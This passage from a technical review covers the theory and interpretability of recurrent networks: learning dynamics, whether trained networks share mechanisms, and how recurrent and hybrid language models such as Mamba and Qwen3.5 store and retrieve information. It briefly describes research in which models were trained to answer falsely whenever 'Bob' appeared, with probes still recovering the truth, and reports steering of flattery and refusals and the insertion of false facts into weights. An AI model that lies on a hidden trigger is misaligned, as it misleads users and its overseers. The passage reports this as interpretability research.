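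Each output weight changes slowly, in proportion to the current error multiplied by the activity of its unit. Adding up these changes gives the average output at time t:

y(t) = α ∫ (error at time s) × C(t, s) ds

The integral runs over all earlier times s, α is the learning rate, and C(t, s) measures how similar the network's activity at time t is to its activity at time s. An old correction therefore helps only if the activity still resembles what it was at the time of the correction. In a chaotic network this similarity vanishes after 20 to 30 units of time, so at first the output grows slowly. But the output feeds back as a steady push on every unit, which gives the activity a part that doesn't fluctuate and makes corrections last longer.

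The push also moves units toward the flat ends of their tanh curves, where they pass on disturbances less strongly. Chaos ends when

g² × average of (slope of tanh)² = 1

The same condition separates chaos from stability in an untrained network, but here learning brings the network to it while the gain g stays fixed. For g = 1.3, Vaidya calculates that the fluctuations should stop when the output reaches 20% of its target, whatever the learning rate.

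Vaidya compared the theory with 33 simulated networks of 5,000 units. The fluctuations stopped at about the predicted output, and the average output and correlations followed the predicted curves closely. However, the simulated networks began to learn at different times, which the theory doesn't predict. Vaidya removed this variation by shifting the runs in time so that they all reached 80% of the target together. The shift guarantees some agreement at that point, but not the shape of the curve or the output at which the fluctuations stop.

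The recurrent weights never change in this model, and the network receives no input to remember. In a recurrent language model, training changes these weights, and the output must change after each word. Vaidya calls learning in the recurrent weights an important next step.

### Guarantees for very wide networks

The most general guarantees for nonlinear networks apply when the number of units, or width, is enormous. In 2019, Allen-Zhu and co-authors proved that gradient descent can make the training error of a wide enough recurrent network arbitrarily small. The required width grows polynomially with the number of training sequences and their length.

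Proofs of this kind rely on the weights barely moving during training. When a network has very many weights, small changes to each can change the output a lot, and the output is then almost a linear function of those changes. A fixed function called the neural tangent kernel then describes the whole of training. For any two inputs, it gives how much a training step on one changes the output for the other. In 2021 Alemohammad and co-authors derived this kernel for recurrent networks, including for pairs of sequences of different lengths.

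Researchers call this regime lazy learning. The theory explains why training succeeds but almost nothing about learned mechanisms, because the network learns hardly any. Its hidden states respond to a sequence much as they did before training, and the output comes from a new combination of those random responses. By contrast, training produced the line attractors in the sentiment networks. The required width is also unrealistic, since the number of units in a language model would have to grow as a power of the number of training texts.

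Learning in a recurrent network isn't necessarily lazy just because each weight changes only slightly. In a network of 10,000 units, random weights are typically about 0.01 in size, and the weight matrix's eigenvalues lie in a disc of radius 1. Adding 0.0002 to every weight changes each by only 2% of that typical size, but it creates a new eigenvalue near 2, well outside the disc. Schuessler and colleagues point out that such an eigenvalue can change a network's behaviour so much that the linear approximation fails.

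Proca and colleagues measured how much the kernel of small linear networks changed during training. It changed more for longer sequences, and it changed substantially even when the starting weights were fairly large. Recurrence therefore seems to move networks away from the lazy regime, although greater width can move them back.

Bordelon and colleagues give an exact limit for their linear task. If the starting eigenvalues of an infinitely wide network fill a disc of radius σ, lazy learning can produce the decay rate c\* only when

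1 − σ < c\* < 1 + σ

A time constant of 100 therefore requires σ above 0.99, so the random network must already contain modes almost that slow. With smaller starting weights, the recurrent matrix has to change, and the initial kernel no longer describes what the network learns.

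## Do networks trained on the same task arrive at the same mechanism?

Gradient descent starts from random weights, so training a network twice produces two different sets of weights. If both networks still work in the same way, an explanation of one also covers the other, and a theory could predict which mechanism a task will produce. But if every training run produces its own mechanism, researchers can only explain networks one at a time.

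The answer depends on what counts as the same mechanism. Requiring the same weights is too strict, because 2⁹⁹ different matrices give the same 100-unit memory. Every network that has learned the task gives nearly the same outputs, so comparing those can miss differences in mechanism. Most researchers therefore compare features of the networks' dynamics, such as the arrangement of fixed points or the paths that the hidden state follows.

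### Matching fixed points

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained vanilla networks, update-gate networks, GRUs and LSTMs. They varied the activation function (tanh or ReLU), the size (three values from 64 to 256 units) and the strength of a penalty on large weights (four values). They trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts, giving 2,880 networks per task. The tasks were the 3-bit memory, the sine waves, and a version of the monkeys' task in which a context signal selects one of two noisy inputs for the network to add up.

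The researchers compared the networks in two ways. The first compared geometry. They gave two networks the same inputs, recorded the hidden states, and kept the directions that accounted for about 95% of the variance. They then found the linear transformation that best aligned the two recordings and used the average correlation after alignment as the similarity score.

To compare dynamics on the 3-bit memory task, the researchers started each network 100 times from states close to each fixed point and recorded where the state went. They used the results to draw a graph whose arrows show how often the state moves from one fixed point to another, but not the shape of the path it takes.

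The geometry differed systematically between architectures, and between tanh and ReLU networks, but the graphs were very similar for all the architectures. A typical network had eight attractors and saddles with one, two or three unstable directions, the same types of point as three separate one-bit memories have. In the sine-wave task, every architecture had one fixed point per frequency, and nearby states rotated at close to the right speed.

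Scores based on geometry can also be misleading. In one comparison on the context task, a trained tanh network scored as more similar to an untrained ReLU network than to a trained one.

The agreement has limits. The method can compare only graphs with equal numbers of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded every network that did not have the most common number. The discarded networks were fewer than 10% of the total, but they are the most likely to work differently. Sussillo and Barak's 2013 network, which had two points with four unstable directions, would not have matched the typical graph either. In the context task, all the architectures formed an approximate line attractor, but its detailed structure varied between tanh and ReLU networks. Gated networks also spread the running total over many slow modes, while vanilla networks used one.

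### Several ways to copy an interval

In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) found much more variety. They trained 400 vanilla networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives a "Ready" pulse and, 20 to 50 steps later, a "Set" pulse. It must then wait for the same interval and produce its own pulse.

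In one trained network, the state moved around a loop after Ready, and Set sent it to a different region to time the second interval. Another network timed both intervals along a single path that ended in the output pulse, and Set moved the state to a different point on that path. Both performed well on the training intervals. But if Set comes too late, the single-path network's state reaches the end of the path and the network produces its pulse anyway, while the other network's state keeps circling.

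To count the types of solution, Turner and colleagues reduced each network to a small graph by merging states with the same output and the same possible pasts and futures. Four graphs covered 93% of the 400 networks. How often each solution occurred depended on the architecture, and the most common one among GRUs occurred in none of the vanilla networks.

They also trained a network of two units, which has only four recurrent weights, to move its state from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in 10 units of time. After training from 10,000 random starts, some networks had an attractor near the target and others had a loop that passed near it. In a third group, the state went through the target and then faded to zero. The task sets no requirement after time 10, so all three solutions are correct.

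Turner and colleagues conjecture that their results disagree with the 2019 results because their tasks require an informative output only at the end of a trial, whereas the 2019 tasks require one at every moment. When they trained networks on the context task from 2019, the networks differed in degree but not in kind, which fits the conjecture. The disagreement may also arise because they tested their networks on inputs outside the training range, and some of the differences appeared only on those inputs.

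*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports another example, in which networks trained on the same task with the same loss developed several different internal structures. In most training runs, however, the units that produced the slow theta rhythm stayed fairly independent. The paper recommends checking any proposed mechanism across many runs.

### What changes the spread

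In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how much networks differ and what affects the difference. They trained 3,400 vanilla networks on four tasks: storing bits, comparing two pulses across a delay, producing sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction.

They compared each pair of recurrent matrices after reordering the units to match as closely as possible. To compare dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicts each network's recorded activity one step ahead, then compared the rules after rotating them to match as closely as possible. To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and measured how much the errors varied between networks. The table shows how each change affected the differences between networks.

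| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| More feature learning | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| More units | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalty favouring low rank or few connections | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

The first row supports Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, which says that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways. For example, Huang and colleagues trained networks to compare two pulses. When the networks had to report the size of the difference as well as its sign, they formed additional line attractors and their dynamics became more alike.

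Lazy networks differ in their dynamics because they start from different random weights. Stronger feature learning, the opposite of lazy learning, makes networks' dynamics more similar on the training task but their behaviour less similar on longer trials, perhaps because the networks overfit.

When Huang and colleagues tested the effect of size, they held the strength of feature learning constant as they added units. Without that control, larger networks tend to become lazier, and their dynamics may differ more.

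The weight column probably overstates the real differences. Reversing the signs of half the units in the 100-unit memory doesn't change how it works, but no reordering of the units makes the new matrix match the old one, so this measure counts the two versions as different. You also can't tell from an average distance how many types of mechanism there are. "Harder" in these experiments mostly means more copies of a simple task or a longer delay, so the first row is weak evidence about tasks that are complicated in other ways.

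### Mechanisms that ordinary training avoids

Networks may also share a mechanism because standard training favours certain solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) tests this by training networks one after another and penalising each for activity that a linear formula could predict from the activity of earlier networks. On every task, the later networks stored information in patterns of activity that changed over time, rather than in fixed-point attractors and slow regions. Some outperformed ordinary networks on difficult conditions outside the training range.

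*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) explains how such a preference can arise. The network receives a number and must output it after a delay. A simplified version with a delay of a few steps shows the two extremes.

A single unit with a recurrent weight of 1 can hold the number. If the number is 1, the state is 1 at each of three steps, and the squared activity adds up to 3. Alternatively, a chain of three units can pass the number along. The input sets the first unit to 0.01, and each connection multiplies the value by 10:

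(0.01, 0, 0) → (0, 0.1, 0) → (0, 0, 1)

The output comes from the last unit. The squared activity adds up to only 1.01, but the squared recurrent weights add up to 200 instead of 1. The chain is also fragile, because an error of 0.01 in the first unit at the first step changes the output by 1, compared with 0.01 for the same error in the holding unit.

Qian and Pehlevan prove that a linear network can't avoid this trade-off. If E is the total squared activity and S is the sensitivity of the output to noise, then for a delay τ

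E × S ≥ τ²

They also trained tanh networks to remember either +1 or −1. When they mainly penalised large weights, the networks stored the two values in separate attractors. When they penalised activity strongly enough, the attractors disappeared and the state followed a timed path that peaked when the output was due.

Ordinary training favours small weights even without a penalty on large ones, and all 96 combinations in the 2019 comparison included such a penalty. The fixed points that recurred there may therefore be due to the training as well as the tasks. A theory could still predict the mechanism, but it would need to take both into account.

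### Fifteen tasks in one network

The same mechanism can also recur within a single network. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on 15 related tasks, with an input indicating which task to perform. In the MemoryPro task, for example, the network receives a direction, stores it through a delay, and then responds in that direction. In MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction.

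The networks stored a direction on an approximate ring attractor, which is a line attractor bent into a circle. They used the same ring for several tasks. Driscoll and colleagues call such a reusable piece of dynamics a motif.

To check whether two tasks share a motif, Driscoll and colleagues changed the task input from one task's value to the other's in about 20 small steps and searched for fixed points at each step. For two tasks that required sorting directions into categories, the relevant fixed point moved smoothly and its stability hardly changed, so the tasks seem to share it. For a task with a delayed opposite response and one with an immediate response, the relevant fixed point jumped and its stability changed. They acknowledge that changing the inputs along a different route might still reveal a shared point.

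Silencing one group of units gave more direct evidence, since it lowered performance only on tasks with a delayed response. Networks nearly ten times larger also shared motifs, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing. The trained networks grouped the tasks in similar ways across 48 combinations of settings, although the exact arrangement of fixed points varied.

*Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) reports a ring-like memory in another network trained on 15 of these tasks. The ring appeared when the signal to wait was on, and the states collapsed toward a single point when it was off. In Driscoll and colleagues' network trained only on MemoryPro, the ring remained after the signal was turned off. So the memory motif recurred, but the networks may have differed in what happened to it at the response.

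If motifs recur more reliably than whole networks, a theory could begin with a list of motifs and rules for combining them. But one can't tell from a motif which task produced it. Torre and colleagues trained networks to imitate chains of two to five latent states, and the networks trained on longer chains did not have more slow regions in the loop. Only the mapping from the loop to the output differed, so counting slow regions would not reveal the number of latent states.

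### When the evidence fits more than one mechanism

Even a complete recording of a network's activity may not identify its mechanism. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) illustrates this with two linear networks that follow the same path and have the same eigenvalues. A simple pair of this kind is

Network A: x(new) = 0.9x, y(new) = 0.5y

Network B: x(new) = 0.9x + 0.3y, y(new) = 0.5y

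Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, both networks give x = 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, while y stays at 0. Both also have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5. But setting y to 1 changes the later values of x in network B and not in network A. Finding this connection from y to x requires intervening on y or inspecting the weights.

The intervention needed to tell two mechanisms apart depends on the mechanisms. Leaving out the Set pulse distinguishes the two ways of timing an interval. Changing the state at different steps distinguishes the holding unit from the chain, because a change to the holding unit has the same effect on the output at any step, while in the chain the effect depends on which unit is changed and when.

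Such pushes also show when the most active units are not the ones that influence the output. The last unit in the chain accounts for 99% of the squared activity, but at the first step only the first unit affects the output. Qian and Pehlevan found something similar in networks trained to reproduce a signal from the motor cortex of mice choosing between left and right. The more they penalised activity, the more often a push along a direction with little activity could reverse the network's choice. Other researchers have seen directions with little activity exert this kind of influence in the mouse cortex itself.

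Other interventions are less decisive. If silencing some units changes nothing, other units may be doing the same job. A successful edit to a stored item can also fit more than one explanation, as happened in the largest GRUs trained to repeat sequences.

Sometimes no intervention can distinguish two explanations, because they describe the same facts in different words. Suppose one linear unit, p, adds up the evidence for an answer, another, n, adds up the evidence against it, and the output is p − n. One researcher could say that the network keeps two totals and subtracts them. Another could say that it keeps a running balance, p − n, and a sum, p + n, which doesn't affect the output. Either pair of numbers can be calculated from the other, so both descriptions predict the same result for every intervention.

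Nonlinearity can give a reason to prefer one description over the other. If neither unit can exceed 10, then 15 points for and 5 against give an output of 5 instead of 10. This is easy to explain using two totals, because the total for stops at 10, but explaining it using a balance and a sum takes a complicated rule. Driscoll and colleagues found a related effect in their 15-task networks. When units could take only positive values, the motifs corresponded to separate groups of units. Tanh networks had similar groupings of tasks, but these did not correspond to individual units.

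## Do the explanations hold for large recurrent language models?

Most of the networks explained so far have at most a few hundred units, and researchers chose simple tasks for them. A current recurrent language model has billions of weights and is trained on a large part of the public internet. The fixed-point searches that worked on small networks have revealed little about these models. Most of what researchers know about them comes from methods invented for transformers and from a counting argument about memory.

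### Recurrent layers in current models

Transformers replaced recurrent networks in language processing because of attention. For every token (a word or part of a word), an attention layer stores two vectors, a key and a value. To process the current token, the layer computes a third vector, the query, and compares it with all the stored keys. It then reads mainly the values whose keys match the query. The layer keeps an entry for every token, but this store, called the cache, grows with the text, while a recurrent layer's state stays the same size.

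Recurrence has since returned in several designs, such as RWKV, Mamba and xLSTM (the family that includes the sLSTM). *RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) presented its design as a recurrent network for the transformer era. Gated linear attention, the group that includes Gated DeltaNet, is also recurrent despite its name, because it keeps a fixed-size matrix as its state.

A few language models, such as Falcon-Mamba-7B, have only recurrent layers. The larger recent ones are hybrids that also contain attention layers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a hybrid of Mamba and attention with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active per token. NVIDIA followed it in October with two more hybrids, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models have three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, while IBM's Granite 4.0-H models have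 only four attention layers out of 40. Any explanation of these hybrids therefore has to cover attention as well as recurrence.

### Decay that depends on the input

In a fixed linear recurrence, the matrices A and B are the same for every token. Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, write out the updates of successive Mamba versions. For Mamba-2 the update is, in slightly different notation,

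hₜ = e^(−aΔₜ) hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ Bₜ xₜ

Here a is a positive constant, and the network computes Δₜ and Bₜ from the current token. If Δₜ and Bₜ were constant, this would be a fixed linear recurrence.

The number Δₜ works like a gate. With a = 1, a token with Δₜ = 0.001 leaves 99.9% of the old state and writes almost nothing, while a token with Δₜ = 5 leaves less than 1% and writes strongly. A fact can therefore keep 37% of its original strength after 1,000 unimportant tokens (Δₜ = 0.001), then lose almost all of that at the next important one (Δₜ = 5).

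Gated DeltaNet also compares each new value with what is already in memory. Suppose the state links a key to the value 5, and a later token links the same key to 7. Simple linear attention adds the values, so a lookup returns 12. The delta rule looks up the old value and adds only the difference, 2. Gated DeltaNet combines this rule with decay, using one decay factor for the whole memory of each head. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate factor for each dimension of the key, so it can forget some information faster than the rest.

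Developers seem to choose between such designs mainly by experiment. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that, in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. The developers therefore adopted it, again with three recurrent layers per attention layer.

### How much can a fixed-size state copy?

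The most useful theorem about these models concerns copying. A model reads a random string of L tokens and then has to repeat it. Once the string has ended, everything the model outputs depends on its state. If the state can take only S different values, the model can produce at most S different outputs. With a vocabulary of D tokens there are Dᴸ possible strings, so

chance of error ≥ 1 − S/Dᴸ

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any model with a fixed-size state. The proof makes no assumptions about the update rule, the number of weights or the training, so it applies to vanilla networks, LSTMs and Mamba.

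They give the example of a state made of 1,000 32-bit numbers, which holds 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, and

32,000 / 15.6 ≈ 2,050 tokens

With 2,051 random tokens, the model could succeed less than once in 40,000 attempts.

Current models have much larger states. In the model that *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes, each Mamba layer has 64 heads, and each head's state is a table of 64 × 128 numbers, or 524,288 numbers per layer. At 16 bits each, one layer could in principle hold about 537,000 random tokens from the same vocabulary. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out such a model copying a very long book.

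Recurrent models fail far sooner in practice. In 2024, Jelassi and colleagues gave language models an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Seventy random ten-digit numbers contain about 2,300 bits, which would fit in 73 numbers of 32 bits each. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that their larger Mamba models had enough bits to store the texts they failed to copy.

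One likely reason is that the layers read their state with linear formulas. A head in Nemotron 3 Nano looks something up by multiplying its table by a vector of 128 numbers. At most 128 such vectors can be linearly independent, so a head can't return exact, arbitrary values for more than 128 keys. The whole model isn't bound by this limit, because different heads can store different items and approximate answers may be good enough. But to use all 8 million bits, the model would have to pack information into the digits of its numbers. Small GRUs have learned a somewhat similar code through training, but only for nine items.

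### What the copying experiments add

Jelassi and colleagues also trained models from scratch, which separates the effect of the architecture from that of the training text. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. In another test, models trained on strings of up to 50 letters had to copy longer ones. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters, while one transformer, which used a position code taken from the theory, stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters.

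A transformer can copy a string by finding where its last few tokens occurred earlier and outputting the token that came next. This fails only if the same few tokens occur twice. In a random string of L tokens drawn from D possible tokens, the chance that any sequence of n tokens repeats is below L²/Dⁿ, which is under 1% for 300 random letters and n = 5. To check whether trained transformers use this method, Jelassi and colleagues planted repeated sequences in the strings. Accuracy held up for repeats of up to four letters and fell for repeats of five or more, as expected if the network matches about five letters at a time.

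The best evidence that memory causes the difference comes from changing the order of the inputs. Models had to find a short sequence in a string and report what followed it. When the sequence came after the string, recurrent models did badly on strings longer than those in training, because they had to store the whole string in case any part was needed. When the sequence came first, they only had to remember it and detect when it appeared in the string, and they succeeded at every length tested.

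Pretrained Mamba models copied ordinary sentences better than the same words in random order, and even the largest model scored zero on 300 shuffled tokens. Ordinary text is easier to compress, so it takes up less of the model's state.

### Why hybrids keep some attention

The theorem doesn't apply to a model with even one attention layer, because that layer's cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues (2024) recommended hybrid models for this reason. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) cites experiments by Waleffe and colleagues (2024) in which adding a small fraction of attention layers removed much of the recurrent models' disadvantage on recall.

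Theory explains why designers keep some attention layers but not how many they should keep. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training Qwen3.5, tests of different mixtures led to a ratio of three recurrent layers to one attention layer. Equal numbers of each wasted memory on the cache, and seven recurrent layers per attention layer weakened recall. At three to one, the cache is about a quarter as large as in a model with attention in every layer.

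The same source reports that removing the recurrent layers multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplied it by about 82. The model has three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers, so the comparison is not equal, but it does show that the recurrent layers in such a model are more than a substitute for attention that takes less computation.

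### Methods that transfer from transformers

In both recurrent language models and transformers, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running vector for the current token. Many interpretability methods read or edit that vector, so they may work whether the layers use attention or recurrence.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested several interpretability methods developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV. To steer a model, they calculated the average difference in its activity between answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't, then added this difference to the model's activity as it ran. In Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. Steering hardly affected flattery or refusals in either model.

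They could also steer by editing the recurrent state, which has no exact equivalent in a transformer. One edit, made just before the answer, led a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model to write its dog story in French. Editing the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of the separate effects, perhaps because changing the stream already alters the state.

The tuned lens is a small trained component that predicts the next token from a middle layer's activity. Its predictions improved steadily from layer to layer in Mamba and RWKV, as they do in transformers. Paulo and colleagues also trained models to give false answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could still recover the true answer from Mamba's activity, scoring above 0.7 on hard questions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

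Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for where Mamba-2.8b recalls facts. They ran the model on a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and again with Pelé's name. They then copied one internal vector at a time from the first run into the second and measured how far the probability of "basketball" recovered. Over 400 facts, the vectors that mattered most were at the last token of the person's name in the early and middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Earlier studies of transformers had found the same pattern.

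Sen Sharma and colleagues could also insert a false fact by adding a rank-one matrix to the weights of one layer. For 10 of 26 kinds of fact, such as the sport someone plays, a linear formula reproduced more than half of Mamba's answers, compared with 11 of 26 for a Pythia transformer of the same size.

Researchers can cut the link between two particular tokens in a transformer to see whether the answer changes, but this method transfers only partly to Mamba. Because Mamba blends earlier tokens into one state, Sen Sharma and colleagues could only block a token's influence on all later tokens at once. Blocking the influence of the words that specify the relation, such as "professionally played", in the early and middle layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to half. In 2025 Endy and co-authors continued this work with a knock-out method for Mamba.

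These successes are useful for monitoring or editing a model, but they explain little about recurrence, because most of the methods would work much the same way if attention replaced recurrence. The state itself is less well understood. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) notes that the way Mamba organises its memory is hard to isolate or interpret. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that finding bottlenecks inside state-space models made it possible to improve the models by steering or by small changes to the architecture.

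### A lookup shared between recurrence and attention

Zeng and colleagues traced a mechanism that does depend on the recurrent state. They gave hybrid models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. The models answered almost perfectly.

To find where the lookup happens, they cut Qwen3.5-9B off after a given layer and took its answer from there. The answers were no better than guessing until they included layer 19, an attention layer. They then ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the output of the three recurrent layers just before layer 19 from the first run into the second, at the final token only. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question in the second run.

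Copying those layers' recurrent states just before the final token worked equally often, while copying the states of two earlier groups of recurrent layers had no effect. So the state of these three layers holds the key named in the question, and the layers use it to form the query for attention. This fits the theorem about memory, because choosing one of eight keys takes only 3 bits, which a fixed-size state can easily hold, and the growing cache stores the dictionary.

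Simply removing the three layers would have given a misleading result. Layer 19's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but the final answers were still 100% correct because later attention layers retrieved the value instead.

Different designs also seem to share the mechanism. Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding layers of a small Granite model, which uses Mamba-2, with those of a small Qwen model, which uses Gated DeltaNet. They fitted linear maps to translate between the two models but changed neither model's weights. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% when they removed the Granite layers without replacing them. A transplant from the larger Granite model into Qwen3.5-9B reached only 46%, compared with 35% with no replacement layers and 75% for the intact model read at the same layer.

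In Qwen3.5-27B, copying any single group of layers failed to redirect the answer, but copying five groups together redirected it in 98% of cases. In a model with 35 billion parameters, copying three groups together redirected it in 75% of cases. The mechanism therefore still exists in larger models, but it is more spread out and harder to find.

This is probably the most detailed causal account so far of what recurrent layers do in a current language model, but it covers only one artificial task, in three prompt formats. It is less complete than the account of the line attractor in the sentiment networks, because it identifies the layers that carry the question but doesn't explain how their states encode it.

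### Why fixed points explain so little here

Researchers still use fixed-point searches, for example on Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues' networks of about 20 units. No one seems to have published a comparable map of how the hidden state of a billion-parameter model moves as it reads. Such a map might not be worth making for a pure Mamba model. If a Mamba-2 layer receives the same input at every step, its update is

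h(new) = αh + c

with α and c constant. The only fixed point is c/(1 − α), and it always attracts because α is below 1. Once the first layer has settled, the next one receives a constant input and settles too, and so on through the stack. A pure Mamba-2 model that reads one token over and over therefore has exactly one resting state, whereas the 3-bit memory had eight. Mamba-2 remembers things by forgetting them slowly, so a list of its fixed points would leave out nearly everything it stores.

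The argument no longer holds when a model writes text, because each output becomes the next input, and this feedback can create attractors, as when a model repeats the same phrase indefinitely. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) measured how such loops end in GPT-2 and Pythia. The chance of escaping a loop depended on the randomness of the sampling, just as a particle's chance of escaping an energy well depends on temperature. However, both models are transformers, and the attractor is in the text they produce, not in a recurrent state.

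The theory of low-rank connections is also hard to apply to Mamba-2. Its recurrence only multiplies each number in the state by α, so there is no matrix of connections between units to factorise. The units interact through the layers in between. Extracting an automaton would mean grouping states with half a million numbers per layer, while the networks in the earlier extraction experiments had at most a few hundred units.

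The closest work to an attractor analysis at this scale follows tokens through the layers instead of through the text. In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) treat depth as time and study where each token's vector would end up in an infinitely deep Mamba model. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions that include identical parameters at every depth, from almost all starting points every token ends up aligned with the direction of the first token or its exact opposite. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, concentration on the first token did increase with depth and dominated the later layers.

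The theorem can describe only a tendency in a real model. If every token's vector reached one of two opposite directions, the last layer could hardly distinguish one context from another, and the model could not predict text. The theorem also does not explain what the model computes before the vectors converge.

### Eigenvalues in a trained language model

Eigenvalues have been more useful than fixed points, partly because the newer designs make them easy to inspect. *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (2025) plots them for each layer of Mamba-2 models trained on the Long Range Arena, which are not language models.

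Mamba-3 shows how theory about eigenvalues can affect design. *Mamba-3* (2026) gave the state complex eigenvalues so that the model could compute more, which agrees with the theorems on state tracking. Each pair of numbers in the state shrinks by a factor ρ and rotates by an angle θ, and both depend on the input. Liang and Song found that Mamba-3 scored 100% on parity with this rotation and 3% without it, where 0% is the score for random guessing.

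Liang and Song then tested whether the rotation matters for language. In trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, they set the rotation angle to zero in several neighbouring layers at a time. Recall of facts changed little, but accuracy often fell sharply on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must use a whole passage to predict its last word. Removing a part that a model has learned to rely on can hurt performance for many reasons, so they also trained smaller models, with 187 million and 444 million parameters, from scratch with and without rotation. Models of both sizes predicted long books better with it. On a set of long-text tasks, rotation raised the larger model's score from 10.6 to 13.2 but made almost no difference to the smaller one's.

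Rotation may help with language mostly by keeping repeated inputs from dominating the memory, rather than by tracking states. Liang and Song found that without rotation, new inputs lined up more closely with the old state, and the state grew larger. By the fixed-point formula, a constant input of 1 and an eigenvalue of 0.9 make the state build up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the state also turns by 90 degrees at each step, the eigenvalue is 0.9i and the state settles at a size of 0.74.
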